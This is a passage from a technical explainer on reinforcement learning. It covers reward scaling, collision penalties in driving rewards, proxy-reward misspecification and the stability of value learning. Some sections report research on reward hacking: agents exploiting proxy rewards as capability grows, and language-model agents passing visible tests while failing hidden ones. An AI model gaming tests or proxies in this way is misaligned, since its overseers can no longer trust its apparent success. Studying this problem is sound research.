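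They also moved the agents to 28 robot-control tasks without retuning them. An agent with Pop-Art and several other self-adjusting components did much better than one with the usual Atari settings. This result is weak evidence about clipping, because the rewards in the new tasks were between 0 and 1, so clipping would not change them. The two agents also differed in how they discounted rewards and how long they repeated each action.

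Other researchers had less success with Pop-Art. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) found it significantly worse than the value-squashing method described below. The agent learned partly from demonstrations, so its data contained highly rewarding states from the start, and the paper suggests that the first updates may have damaged the network before the statistics had adapted. In Wu and colleagues' robot experiments, A2C with Pop-Art got negative returns on four of five tasks and did worse than plain A2C on all five. Wu and colleagues suspect that zero mean and unit variance may be the wrong target for ReLU networks, or that the method suits value-based algorithms better. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the successes of IMPALA and of Hessel and colleagues' A2C agents, which train a policy in the same general way.

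### Scaling the errors or squashing the values

Schaul and colleagues looked for a method with nothing to tune. Their return-based scaling leaves rewards, targets and value estimates in their original units and divides only the prediction errors, by a number σ given by

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × mean(G²).

R stands for the rewards and G for the returns. The formula includes the variance of γ, which is normally a constant, because γ is set to 0 on the last step of an episode, when no future rewards remain.

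Two games with 100-step episodes and γ = 0.99 show what the terms do. In the first, the only reward is 1 on the last step. Var(R) is about 0.01, the second term adds 0.004, and σ is about 0.12, so the method makes the errors about eight times larger to compensate for the reward being rare. In the second game, every step earns 1. Var(R) is 0, so the rewards can't be divided by their standard deviation. But the returns range from 1 to 63, depending on how much of the episode is left, so the second term is about 17 and σ is about 4.

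Schaul and colleagues also explain why two other simple remedies are inadequate. Dividing returns by their standard deviation ignores their order, which matters because the same returns are harder to learn when they jump about than when they change smoothly. Dividing by 1/(1 − γ), which allows for the largest possible sum of rewards, is too cautious because typical errors are much smaller than the largest possible ones.

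Return-based scaling narrowed the range of average losses across the 57 Atari games. It improved performance most when one network learned several kinds of value at once. In one experiment, the network had ten outputs, covering five discount factors from 0 to 1 with both clipped and original rewards. As with Pop-Art, the statistics must include a sudden large reward before the agent learns from it, which takes some care when many machines collect data in parallel.

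Both methods are linear, so a ghost worth 160 pellets stays worth 160 pellets, and the network still has to represent very large and very small values in the same units. Another approach trains the network to predict a compressed version of the value. To form a target, the agent undoes the compression of the next state's estimate, multiplies by γ, adds the reward, and compresses the result. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this had become the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards and was used in Agent57, the leading agent at the time.

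DreamerV3, an agent that Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, uses a compression called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|).

The symlog function, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), barely changes values near 0 but shrinks large ones, turning 10 into 2.4 and 1,600 into 7.4. It treats positive and negative values symmetrically and needs no running statistics. Its inverse restores any single number exactly.

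Averaging symlogs can change which action has the higher average. Suppose one action always returns 100, while another returns 0 or 1,000 with equal probability and so averages 500. The symlog of 100 is 4.6. The symlogs of 0 and 1,000 are 0 and 6.9, which average 3.5, equivalent to a return of 31. A network trained to predict the average symlog would therefore give the first action the higher value. DreamerV3 avoids this by predicting probabilities for a set of values, spaced more widely the further they are from 0, and using those probabilities to average the values in the original units.

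| Method | What it alters | Worth of a 1,600-point ghost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to ±1 | Each reward | 1 pellet | Changes the objective |
| Pop-Art | Zero point and unit of the network's output | 160 pellets | Statistics may lag behind the data |
| Return-based scaling | Size of the errors | 160 pellets | Network must still output very large values |
| Squashing | Network's output | 160 pellets if the outcome is certain | Can undervalue risky actions if averaged after squashing |

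Like soft actor-critic, DreamerV3 rewards its policy for randomness, so it also needs a consistent scale for returns. It divides returns by the spread between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if that spread is greater than 1. Dividing by a smaller spread would magnify noise in tasks where the agent has found little reward so far.

### Adding 100 to every reward

In theory, adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested this in practice by turning standard robot simulations into endless tasks. In five of them, the robot was never reset. In another five, a robot that fell or flipped over lost 10 points and went back to a starting position. In the last five, the agent chose when to reset. A reset did not end the task, so the agent still counted the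 rewards that came after it.

They then added 100 to every reward and trained four common algorithms, with ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination of task and algorithm. They subtracted the 100 again before comparing the agents' advantage over random behaviour with and without the shift. A change of −100% means the whole advantage was lost. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations, and in about a dozen the agent ended up worse than random. Subtracting 100 from every reward instead had similar effects.

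The value of a state in an endless task has two parts. The first is the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, which is the same for every state. The second is how much better or worse than average the state is, and only this part helps the agent choose. In the endless version of Humanoid, a robot with a human shape, a good agent earns about 8 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the first part is about 800. Adding 100 to every reward raises it to about 10,800. A 1% estimation error then grows from about 8 points to 108, which is enough to hide many differences between states.

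Raising γ to 0.999 has a similar effect without any shift, because it multiplies the common part by 10. On Humanoid with automatic resets, this reduced the four algorithms' advantage over random behaviour by 42% to 75%.

A small constant can still be useful. Adding b to every reward has the same effect on learning as lowering every initial value estimate by b/(1 − γ), which is why a negative shift encouraged exploration in the maze described earlier.

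Sun and colleagues also used this effect to improve random network distillation, an exploration method that gives the agent a bonus for states that a network has not yet learned to predict. The agent gets the bonus only after visiting such a state, so the bonus can't make an untried action attractive beforehand. Adding a negative shift made untried actions attractive and improved learning considerably. They also trained several value estimates in parallel, each with a different shift, to balance exploration against using what the agent already knew.

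With a shift of 100 and γ = 0.99, however, the initial estimates are wrong by 10,000 points. Subtracting 100 from the rewards makes these estimates optimistic, which can help agents explore, but it hurt Wan and colleagues' agents in nearly all cases. At this size, the difficulty of learning such large values appears to outweigh any benefit from optimism.

### Subtracting the average reward

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues tested reward centring, which Naik and colleagues proposed in 2024. The agent keeps an estimate r̄ of its average reward and subtracts r̄ from every reward, so the network no longer has to learn the part of the value that all states share.

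A running average of past rewards is the obvious estimate, but many algorithms learn from old data or from deliberately random actions, and the average reward in those data isn't the average under the policy being learned. The preferred version therefore learns r̄ from the same errors as the values. After moving from state s to s′ with reward R, the agent computes

δ = R − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s),

and then raises V(s) by αδ and r̄ by ηαδ, where α and η are small positive numbers. If someone adds 100 to every reward, the errors are positive at first, and r̄ rises along with the values until it has absorbed most of the shift.

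Centring does not remove quite all of the average value. In the simple case where the agent stores a separate value for each of N states, it removes a fraction ηN/(1 − γ + ηN). With 100 states, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is about 99%, which reduces an average value of 10,000 to about 99.

The table shows how a shift of +100 affected the four algorithms on Humanoid with automatic resets. As before, −100% means no better than random.

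| Algorithm | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −106% | −3% |
| TD3 | −132% | −8% |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | −114% | −3% |
| PPO | −46% | −2% |

Centring also helped with unshifted rewards. For soft actor-critic, Wan and colleagues report an average improvement of 158% over the 15 robot tasks. Nearly all of this comes from Swimmer, a snake-like robot that the uncentred agent barely learned to control. Without Swimmer, the average is 7%. DQN improved by about 11% on average over six Atari games. The running average of past rewards also worked well despite its theoretical flaw, but less well than the version that learns from errors.

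Making an agent more far-sighted still hurts its performance. On Humanoid, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the centred agents' advantage by 3% to 13%, much less than before, but on some tasks without resets the loss was still around 50%. Naik and colleagues had found that a higher γ only slowed learning in smaller problems, but Wan and colleagues conclude that γ is still worth tuning in larger tasks.

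Centring is safe only if the task has no end. The wolf that crashed after 2 seconds lost 1.2 points, an average reward of −0.6 per second. Subtracting this average would add 0.6 to the reward for every second, turning the time penalty of 0.1 into a bonus of 0.5. The wolf might stop crashing, but if a catch ended the game, it could gain reward by delaying the catch. Pop-Art also subtracts a mean, but it adds the mean back before using the estimate in the next target, so the agent's task stays the same.

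## Weighing collisions against progress in driving and traffic control

Rescaling a single component of a reward can change the best policy, which matters a great deal in driving, where the reward is usually a weighted sum:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x measures something the designer cares about, such as metres covered or collisions, and its weight w sets the reward or penalty per unit. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collisions, speed and distance from the centre of the lane among the most common components. The reward function in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has at least 19 coefficients, including separate ones for jerk, abrupt steering and unnecessary idling.

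The reward weights determine how much extra progress makes up for a collision. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 10 points for a collision, it scores higher by colliding whenever that lets it drive more than 10 extra metres.

### Auditing published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers, ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten gave a thorough account of its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions, so they got the missing details from the researchers who wrote the other nine.

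They propose eight checks. Four reveal definite faults: a reward for a style of driving instead of an outcome, a ranking of drives that people would reject, too much tolerance for risk, and a bad habit that the reward encourages. The other four look for warning signs: an important outcome left out, an outcome counted twice, a reward tuned by watching agents learn, and an incomplete published description. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a style of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, which is unsafe when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

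Knox and colleagues compared the returns of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never moves. Almost anyone would prefer the car that never moves, but the crashing car had the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison.

One of the seven came with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed, and it subtracted 2 points for leaving the lane completely. The weight on collision damage was 0.00002, and Knox and colleagues describe the damage as a number from 0 to 1. Crashing halfway along a 1-kilometre route earns about 501 points (500 for progress, plus 3 for speed, minus 2 for leaving the lane), while standing still earns 0. The collision penalty would have to exceed 501 points for crashing to score lower than standing still.

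### From three returns to a collision rate

A reward function must not only rank outcomes correctly but also reflect how much risk of a crash is acceptable. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the collision rate at which driving and staying put have the same expected return.

One case that Knox and colleagues examine is an agent that Isele and colleagues trained in 2018 to get through an intersection. The agent received −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. The time limit is 20 seconds, and rewards are not discounted. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing covers 20 metres in 4 seconds.

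| Outcome | Time penalty | Other reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing safely | 20 × −0.01 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashing halfway | 10 × −0.01 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Staying put | 100 × −0.01 | 0 | −1 |

If the car crosses safely with probability p and otherwise crashes, setting off is exactly as good as staying put when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835.

At this indifference point, the car makes 0.835/0.165, or about 5.06, safe crossings for every crash. It covers 20 metres on each safe crossing and 10 metres before the crash, so it travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 kilometres per collision. A car that crashes less often than this, such as once every 120 metres, earns more reward on average by driving than by not driving.

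None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. Even under the strictest, which breaks even at about 1 kilometre per collision, driving was worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

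The same calculation can be reversed to find the penalty needed for a given safety standard. For the intersection, requiring K kilometres per collision takes a penalty of 90K points. The drunk teenagers manage roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision, so holding the car to their standard would take a penalty of 180,000 points instead of 10. A network would then have to learn from rewards of +1 and −180,000 together, which is the problem of scale from the previous section. Clipping the penalty to 1 would make the car's incentives worse, because a crash halfway would then give a return of −1.1, barely less than staying put.

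The time limit also affects the result, as it did for the wolf. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds in scenes where the view was blocked. Staying put then gives a return of −3, and if nothing else changes, the break-even point falls from 110 metres per collision to about 47.

Small penalties are still in use. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If these were the only rewards and staying put returned 0, a car that would either arrive or hit a pedestrian would maximize its expected reward by setting off whenever its chance of arriving was above 37.5%. The full reward also includes terms for speed and progress, which make driving more attractive, though a training method designed for safety may limit the risk in other ways.

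### Why designers keep the penalty low

The indifference point is also a barrier to learning. Under the intersection reward, a beginner that crosses safely less than 83.5% of the time earns more by staying put, just as the wolf earned more by crashing until it could hunt. With a penalty of 180,000, driving becomes worthwhile only when the car crashes less than once in 100,000 crossings. An agent learning from scratch would probably stop driving long before it became that safe.

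Experiments with driving agents show this caution. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents penalized for collisions but not rewarded for driving ended up at nearly zero speed. Another reward, which weighted collisions ten times as heavily as abrupt movements, made agents drive comfortably but often too cautiously. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), where a skidding car has to avoid an obstacle, raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, as did halving the weight on progress.

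Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty to aid learning and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

*CORAL* (2026) uses such a schedule for its penalty for running red lights, which starts in the second stage of training and increases gradually. Its reward for reaching the goal also grows, by 40% of its base value per stage, while its crash penalty stays constant. The crash penalty therefore shrinks relative to the goal reward as training goes on, which is the opposite of what Knox and colleagues recommend.

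### Misweighting and more capable agents

A skilled agent may exploit a wrong weight in ways that a beginner could not. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars among human drivers, setting COVID restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a separate reward they designated as the true one.

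The proxy rewards had three kinds of fault. Misweighted proxies have the right components but the wrong weights. Proxies with an ontological error measure the right idea in the wrong way, such as by using average speed instead of commuting time. Proxies with a scope error measure only part of what matters, such as speed near one junction.

| Fault | Proxies tested | Led to low true reward | Abrupt change with model size |
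|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The harmful misweighting was a penalty for changing lanes that was too small. Suppose the true reward deducts 1 point for each lane change but the proxy deducts only 0.1. An unskilled driver that gains 0.05 points of speed from a lane change has no reason to make one. A better driver that gains 0.5 changes lanes constantly, earning 0.4 points each time under the proxy and losing 0.5 under the true reward. The behaviour switches when the gain passes 0.1, so a small improvement in skill can cause a large drop in the true reward. The wrong weight does harm only when the gain is between 0.1 and 1, because above 1 lane changes are worthwhile under both rewards. This may be why some misweightings turned out to be harmless.

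Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in four of the nine cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. In the best-known case, an ontological error, agents controlled cars joining a highway and were rewarded for average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, which kept the many cars already on the highway moving but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

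The experiments varied capability through training time and action precision as well as network size. In the Atari game, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. This did no harm as the networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. Letting the self-driving cars choose their acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true one. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some where agents exploited the proxy, so a designer cannot rely on poor correlation to reveal a bad proxy.

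The "true" reward here is the one the researchers chose. For the diabetes task, Pan and colleagues treated the expected cost of treatment as the true reward and the patient's health risk as the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) reused the task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, but treated health as the aim and an excessive concern for cost as the fault.

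### Later evidence on capability

More recent results differ on whether more capable models exploit proxies more. *SpecBench* (2026) gave language-model agents long programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests on their programs. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for models with more general ability, although it never disappeared. But a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it cannot write the program, so the gap partly measures lack of skill. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found in its own test environment that only models above a certain size exploited the proxy.

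Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used preferences to correct faulty rewards in Pan and colleagues' tasks, then trained agents on the corrected rewards for longer than usual. Performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and COVID tasks but eventually worsened in the diabetes task, so extra training could still expose errors that the correction had missed.

None of these studies varies an agent's size while keeping a wrong weight fixed. The evidence that more capable agents exploit wrongly weighted sums in particular therefore still comes largely from Pan and colleagues' four cases. One of these went wrong as the agent got larger, and another as it trained for longer.

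### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Designers usually choose the weights by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and try again. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested whether the resulting rewards still work when the algorithm or its settings change.

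Their task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

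Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents ate. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between rankings at two different learning rates was 0.11.

One of these rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents spent about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps without hunger at γ = 0.8, but only 13,000 at γ = 0.99. This is likely because value estimates that start near 0 are too high by up to 5 at γ = 0.8 and by up to 100 at γ = 0.99.

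Changing the algorithm could matter as much as changing the reward. With another reward, a variant of DQN avoided hunger for about 139,000 of a million steps, while A2C did so for about 15,000, averaged over 30 runs.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the task. The plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added other incentives, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

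Most participants had ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed, without adding up the rewards over time. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. An agent that keeps drinking at the water gets 0.3 per step. If it goes to the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which gains 10 × 0.7 = 7 points over drinking. When the food is nine steps away, the thirsty walk back loses 9 × 1.3 = 11.7, so the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. When the food is three steps away, the walk loses only 3.9 and the trip can gain more than it loses, so a designer who tested only that layout would not notice the fault.

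Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted it, meaning that one of their earlier rewards did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This condition is fairly easy to meet, since one algorithm was enough.

The same dependence appears in a much larger driving experiment. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared a popular summed reward, taken from an earlier driving agent called Roach, with a simpler one based on the percentage of the route completed. With 256 examples per update, the summed reward led to a driving score of 34 out of 100 and the simpler one to 21. With 1,024 examples per update, the scores were 2 and 38, so testing only one of these settings would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

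The summed reward also had a loophole. The car earned reward for matching a target speed, which is 0 at a red light, so some agents learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward at the next red light.

### Preferences, constraints and audits

Instead of guessing the weights, designers can ask people which of two drives they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to add to it. People compare drives by the trained agent with drives by a reference policy, which need not be very good. The correction is meant to leave the original reward unchanged where it already agrees with people's choices. Where it disagrees, the training favors lowering the reward for the worse drive over raising it for the better one, because exploits usually come from rewards that are too generous.

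The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone, in all four tasks. However, each result averages only three training runs, and the preferences came from a simulation based on the true reward, so they might be more consistent than real people's preferences.

Preferences between single drives also reveal little about how much risk a person would accept. At the intersection, someone who always prefers the parked car to the crash could be matched by a collision penalty of just over 0.9 or one of 180,000, since both rank the crash below staying put. Finding the right penalty would require asking how many safe trips justify one crash. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every component of the reward in money so that existing estimates can be used. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in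 2020.

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on collisions instead of a price. The agent maximises progress on condition that its collision rate c stays below a limit d. In a common version, training uses the reward

progress − λ × collisions,

and adjusts the multiplier λ after each batch of driving by adding η(c − d), without letting it fall below 0. The penalty rises while the car crashes too often and falls when it drives more safely than required. If someone multiplies the progress reward by 5, λ can grow to match, so the designer does not have to find a new weight.

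Suppose the limit is one crash in 100 trips and η = 10. A car that crashes on 5% of its trips raises λ by 0.4 per update, but a car that never crashes lowers it by only 0.1. If λ overshoots and the car stops driving, it may stay parked for many updates. Compliance with very strict limits is also hard to measure. At one collision per 2,000 kilometres, the car has to drive about 20,000 kilometres to record ten. Each change in λ also changes the reward the agent is learning from.

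Auditing a reward requires no training, only calculating the returns of a few imagined drives. For example, the simple reward in *CaRL* gives 1 point for each percent of the route completed. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point, so crashing halfway returns 49 while staying put returns 0. By Knox and colleagues' standard, staying put should score higher. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that an untrained agent would not lose points for starting to drive, and with much more training data their agent reached a driving score of 64. An audit can therefore lead designers to reject a reward that is useful for training. It can also miss a loophole, such as waiting at green lights, unless someone thinks to calculate its return.

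### The case for tuning by hand

Watching agents learn is a good way to find behaviour that nobody imagined. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, and suspect that designers had already noticed such loopholes and adjusted the rewards to remove them.

The exact weights may also matter less than the choice of components. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests a system that plans a car's movements. Changing the weights had little effect on performance, but removing whole components made it noticeably worse. Designers seem to choose components fairly well. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used an automated search to write rewards for a racing game, and these rewards had the same main categories that people had chosen for an earlier agent: progress, collisions, leaving the track and overtaking.

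Tuning causes trouble mainly when the designer also uses the tuned reward to define success. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards, a task reward that states the goal and a training reward that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the training reward freely and judge every agent by the task reward. An indifference calculation belongs with the task reward, which has to get the acceptable collision rate right. Even a carefully written reward can leave something out, as when a robot meets lava and its designer had only considered other terrain. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) addresses this problem by treating the written reward as evidence and trying to infer the intended reward from it.

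## How often the agent acts and its learning targets are refreshed

Some settings can make an agent fail even when every weight in its reward is right. How long a learning target stays fixed and how many updates the agent makes per observation affect only how it learns. The time between decisions also affects learning, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward too.

### A target that moves with the estimate

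Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards the target

r + γ × (highest estimate among the actions in the next state).

If the agent keeps its estimates in a table, correcting one doesn't change the others. In a neural network the same weights produce all the estimates, so raising the estimate for one state often raises the estimate for the next state, which in turn raises the target. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that methods that learn from such targets usually don't minimise any fixed objective, and that the targets can form a self-reinforcing loop that drives the estimates to infinity.

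In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues give two more reasons why Q-learning with networks is unstable: successive observations resemble each other, and a small change in the estimates can change the policy and therefore the data. Their Atari agent, DQN, addresses both by storing past steps in a replay buffer and training on random samples from it. It also keeps the learning targets steadier by computing them with the frozen copy described in the first section, called the target network. The agent played worse without either the replay buffer or the target network.

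Estimates can diverge even when the targets are frozen between refreshes, as the two-state example from the first section shows. Its estimates are θ and 2θ for a single weight θ, and the agent updates only the first state. All rewards are 0, so the correct value of θ is 0. If θ starts at 1 and γ = 0.99, the frozen copy gives the second state a value of 2, and the target for the first is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Once the agent has fitted this target, θ is 1.98. The next refresh copies this weight, and the target becomes 3.92. Each round of refreshing and fitting multiplies θ by 2γ, or 1.98, so θ exceeds 900 after ten rounds and 850,000 after twenty.

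With 1,000 learning steps between refreshes, this takes 20,000 steps, and with 10,000 it takes 200,000. A longer interval therefore delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. If the interval is too short for the agent to fit the target fully, θ moves only a fraction f of the way to the target and grows by a factor of 1 + 0.98f per refresh. This factor is still more than 1, so no interval makes the estimates converge.

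Small rewards don't help either. Suppose θ starts at the correct value of 0, and the designer then adds a reward of 0.01 for leaving the first state. Each refresh multiplies the estimate by 1.98 and adds 0.01, so it reaches about 8,750 after twenty refreshes. Clipping the rewards would not change the factor of 1.98.

Whether θ converges depends on how often the agent updates each state. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that θ converges to 0 if the agent updates the second state as often as it would visit it, which in their example is several times for each visit to the first. Updating both states equally often is not enough when γ is large. Off-policy learning means learning from data that don't match the policy being learned, and it is unavoidable with a replay buffer full of old experience. The combination of off-policy learning, bootstrapping and a network that shares weights between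 states is called the deadly triad.

They also found that the example converges if the agent can learn a second number u, so that its estimates are θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u). The estimates still grow at first but then return to 0. Deep networks have many adjustable numbers, and in the Atari experiments of 2018 their estimates often rose and fell in the same way.

### What made impossible values more common

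In those experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues compared 336 combinations of settings on each game, running each combination three times. Their comparison used the fact that true values could not exceed 100 when rewards were clipped.

One cause of impossible values is that Q-learning takes the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning reduces this upward bias by choosing the action with one network and taking its value from another. About 10% of runs produced impossible values when the current network chose the action and the frozen copy supplied the value, compared with 33% when the two networks swapped roles and 61% for plain Q-learning. The swapped version also reduces the bias but takes its values from the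 network in training, so taking them from the frozen copy evidently helps too.

The table shows how three other settings affected plain Q-learning.

| Change | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| Counting 10 rewards before the estimate instead of 1 | 94% → 21% |
| Using a larger network instead of a small one | 53% → 67% |
| Replaying steps with large errors far more often | 52% → 77% |

A target that counts ten rewards multiplies the final estimate by 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, and more of the target comes from the rewards the agent received. Replaying some steps more often than others makes the data more off-policy. The result for larger networks contradicted van Hasselt and colleagues' expectation that a more flexible network would behave more like a table. With double Q-learning, network size made little difference.

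Agents with impossible estimates usually played badly, but some with estimates of around 1,000 played reasonably well because they still ranked their actions in roughly the right order. Larger networks also scored better despite their less stable estimates.

All the agents with a frozen copy refreshed it every 2,500 steps in the game, so the experiments support freezing the targets but don't identify the best interval. A long interval delays learning about distant rewards. If each target counts only one reward, and the network doesn't generalise between states, the effect of a reward spreads back one state per refresh. A goal 50 steps away would take 49 refreshes to affect the estimate at the start, or about 120,000 steps at this interval. With ten rewards per target, it would take four refreshes.

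### Many updates per observation

The replay ratio is the number of learning updates per step in the environment. The Atari agents above made one update every four steps, a ratio of 1/4. *R2R2* (2026) gives 1 as the usual limit for off-policy algorithms and notes a recent trend towards about 20. Data from a real robot are slow to collect, so designers want the agent to learn as much as possible from each step. But more updates also give errors more chances to grow before new data arrive. If the designer counts the target-network interval in updates, a higher ratio also refreshes the target network more often per step.

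In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case. A soft actor-critic agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then went back to one update per step. Almost a million steps later, it had still not recovered. The researchers call this tendency to overfit early experience, at the expense of later learning, the primacy bias.

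In another experiment, an agent making nine updates per step performed poorly. A new agent with the same settings learned the task quickly when given the first agent's data. The data were therefore good enough to learn from, and the problem was in the first agent's network.

Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. For soft actor-critic, they reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. The agents usually recovered within a few thousand steps, and average scores rose by about 31% across a set of robot tasks. Resetting only the last layer of an Atari agent improved its performance by about 26%. Each method was tested at its own best replay ratio, so a poor ratio for the agents without resets does not explain the gains. Performance suffered badly when the buffer was emptied as well.

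*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) attributes such failures to diverging value estimates instead. The experiment with the new agent fits both explanations, because a new network has neither overfitted nor built up huge estimates. The paper proposes dividing the features that enter the last layer by their overall length, so that only the last layer's weights can make the estimates large. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports that this method allowed soft actor-critic to use replay ratios of up to 32.

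Later evidence supports the explanation based on value estimates, at least for large networks. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained 64 soft actor-critic agents on the Walker2d robot, with value networks eight times the standard width and four updates per step. The agents differed only in their random seed. A program stopped any run whose errors or estimates exploded, which happened in 31 of the 64 runs within 80,000 steps. With standard networks and smaller batches of data, it stopped none of 24 runs, even at 16 updates per step, though these runs lasted only 40,000 steps.

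Another suspected cause is dormant units, which barely respond to any input. On HalfCheetah, agents kept improving with more than three quarters of their units dormant, and on Walker2d dormancy did not predict which runs would fail. The early growth of the value estimates was a better predictor. Ranking Walker2d runs by this growth up to step 15,000 gave the correct order of failure for about 78% of comparable pairs. At that step, the estimates in the failing runs were typically still about a hundredth of the level at which those runs would be stopped. Abandoning the runs with the fastest-growing estimates at that point saved about 10% of the computation.

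Bu and colleagues also tested layer normalisation. None of the 32 runs with it failed, while 17 of the 32 matching runs without it did. But in the 15 pairs where neither run failed, the agents with layer normalisation earned only about a third as much as those without it, so a designer who looked only at the size of the estimates would have chosen the worse agents.

Work from 2025 and 2026 recommends safeguards for high replay ratios more often than it recommends a particular ratio. *R2R2* lists normalisation, several value networks trained in parallel, and extra data from a learned model of the environment. The survey describes combining two kinds of normalisation, which scaled reliably to a ratio of 5 without resets. *AltNet* (2025) does use resets, but avoids the temporary drop in performance they cause by keeping two networks and letting one act while the other recovers. It outperformed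 ordinary resets at ratios of 1 and 4.

A lower ratio can also be better. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) found that its Atari agents did better at 1/8 than at 1/4. It suggests that fewer updates leave more data from each policy in the buffer, so the learning problem changes more slowly. Double DQN, an older algorithm, did not benefit from the same change, so the ratio has to be tuned for each algorithm.

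### Charging for decisions instead of time

The replay ratio and the target-network interval do not change the rewards, so the failures described so far are all failures to learn. Changing the decision interval, however, can change which behaviour yields the most reward.

The wolf's designers deducted 0.1 points per second. If the program deducted 0.1 per decision instead, the wolf would lose 2 points in a 20-second chase without a catch at one decision per second, and 20 points at ten. The table uses the earlier calculation's assumptions that a successful chase takes 10 seconds and a crash takes 2.

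| Outcome | 1 decision per second | 10 decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Crash after 2 seconds | −1.2 | −3 |
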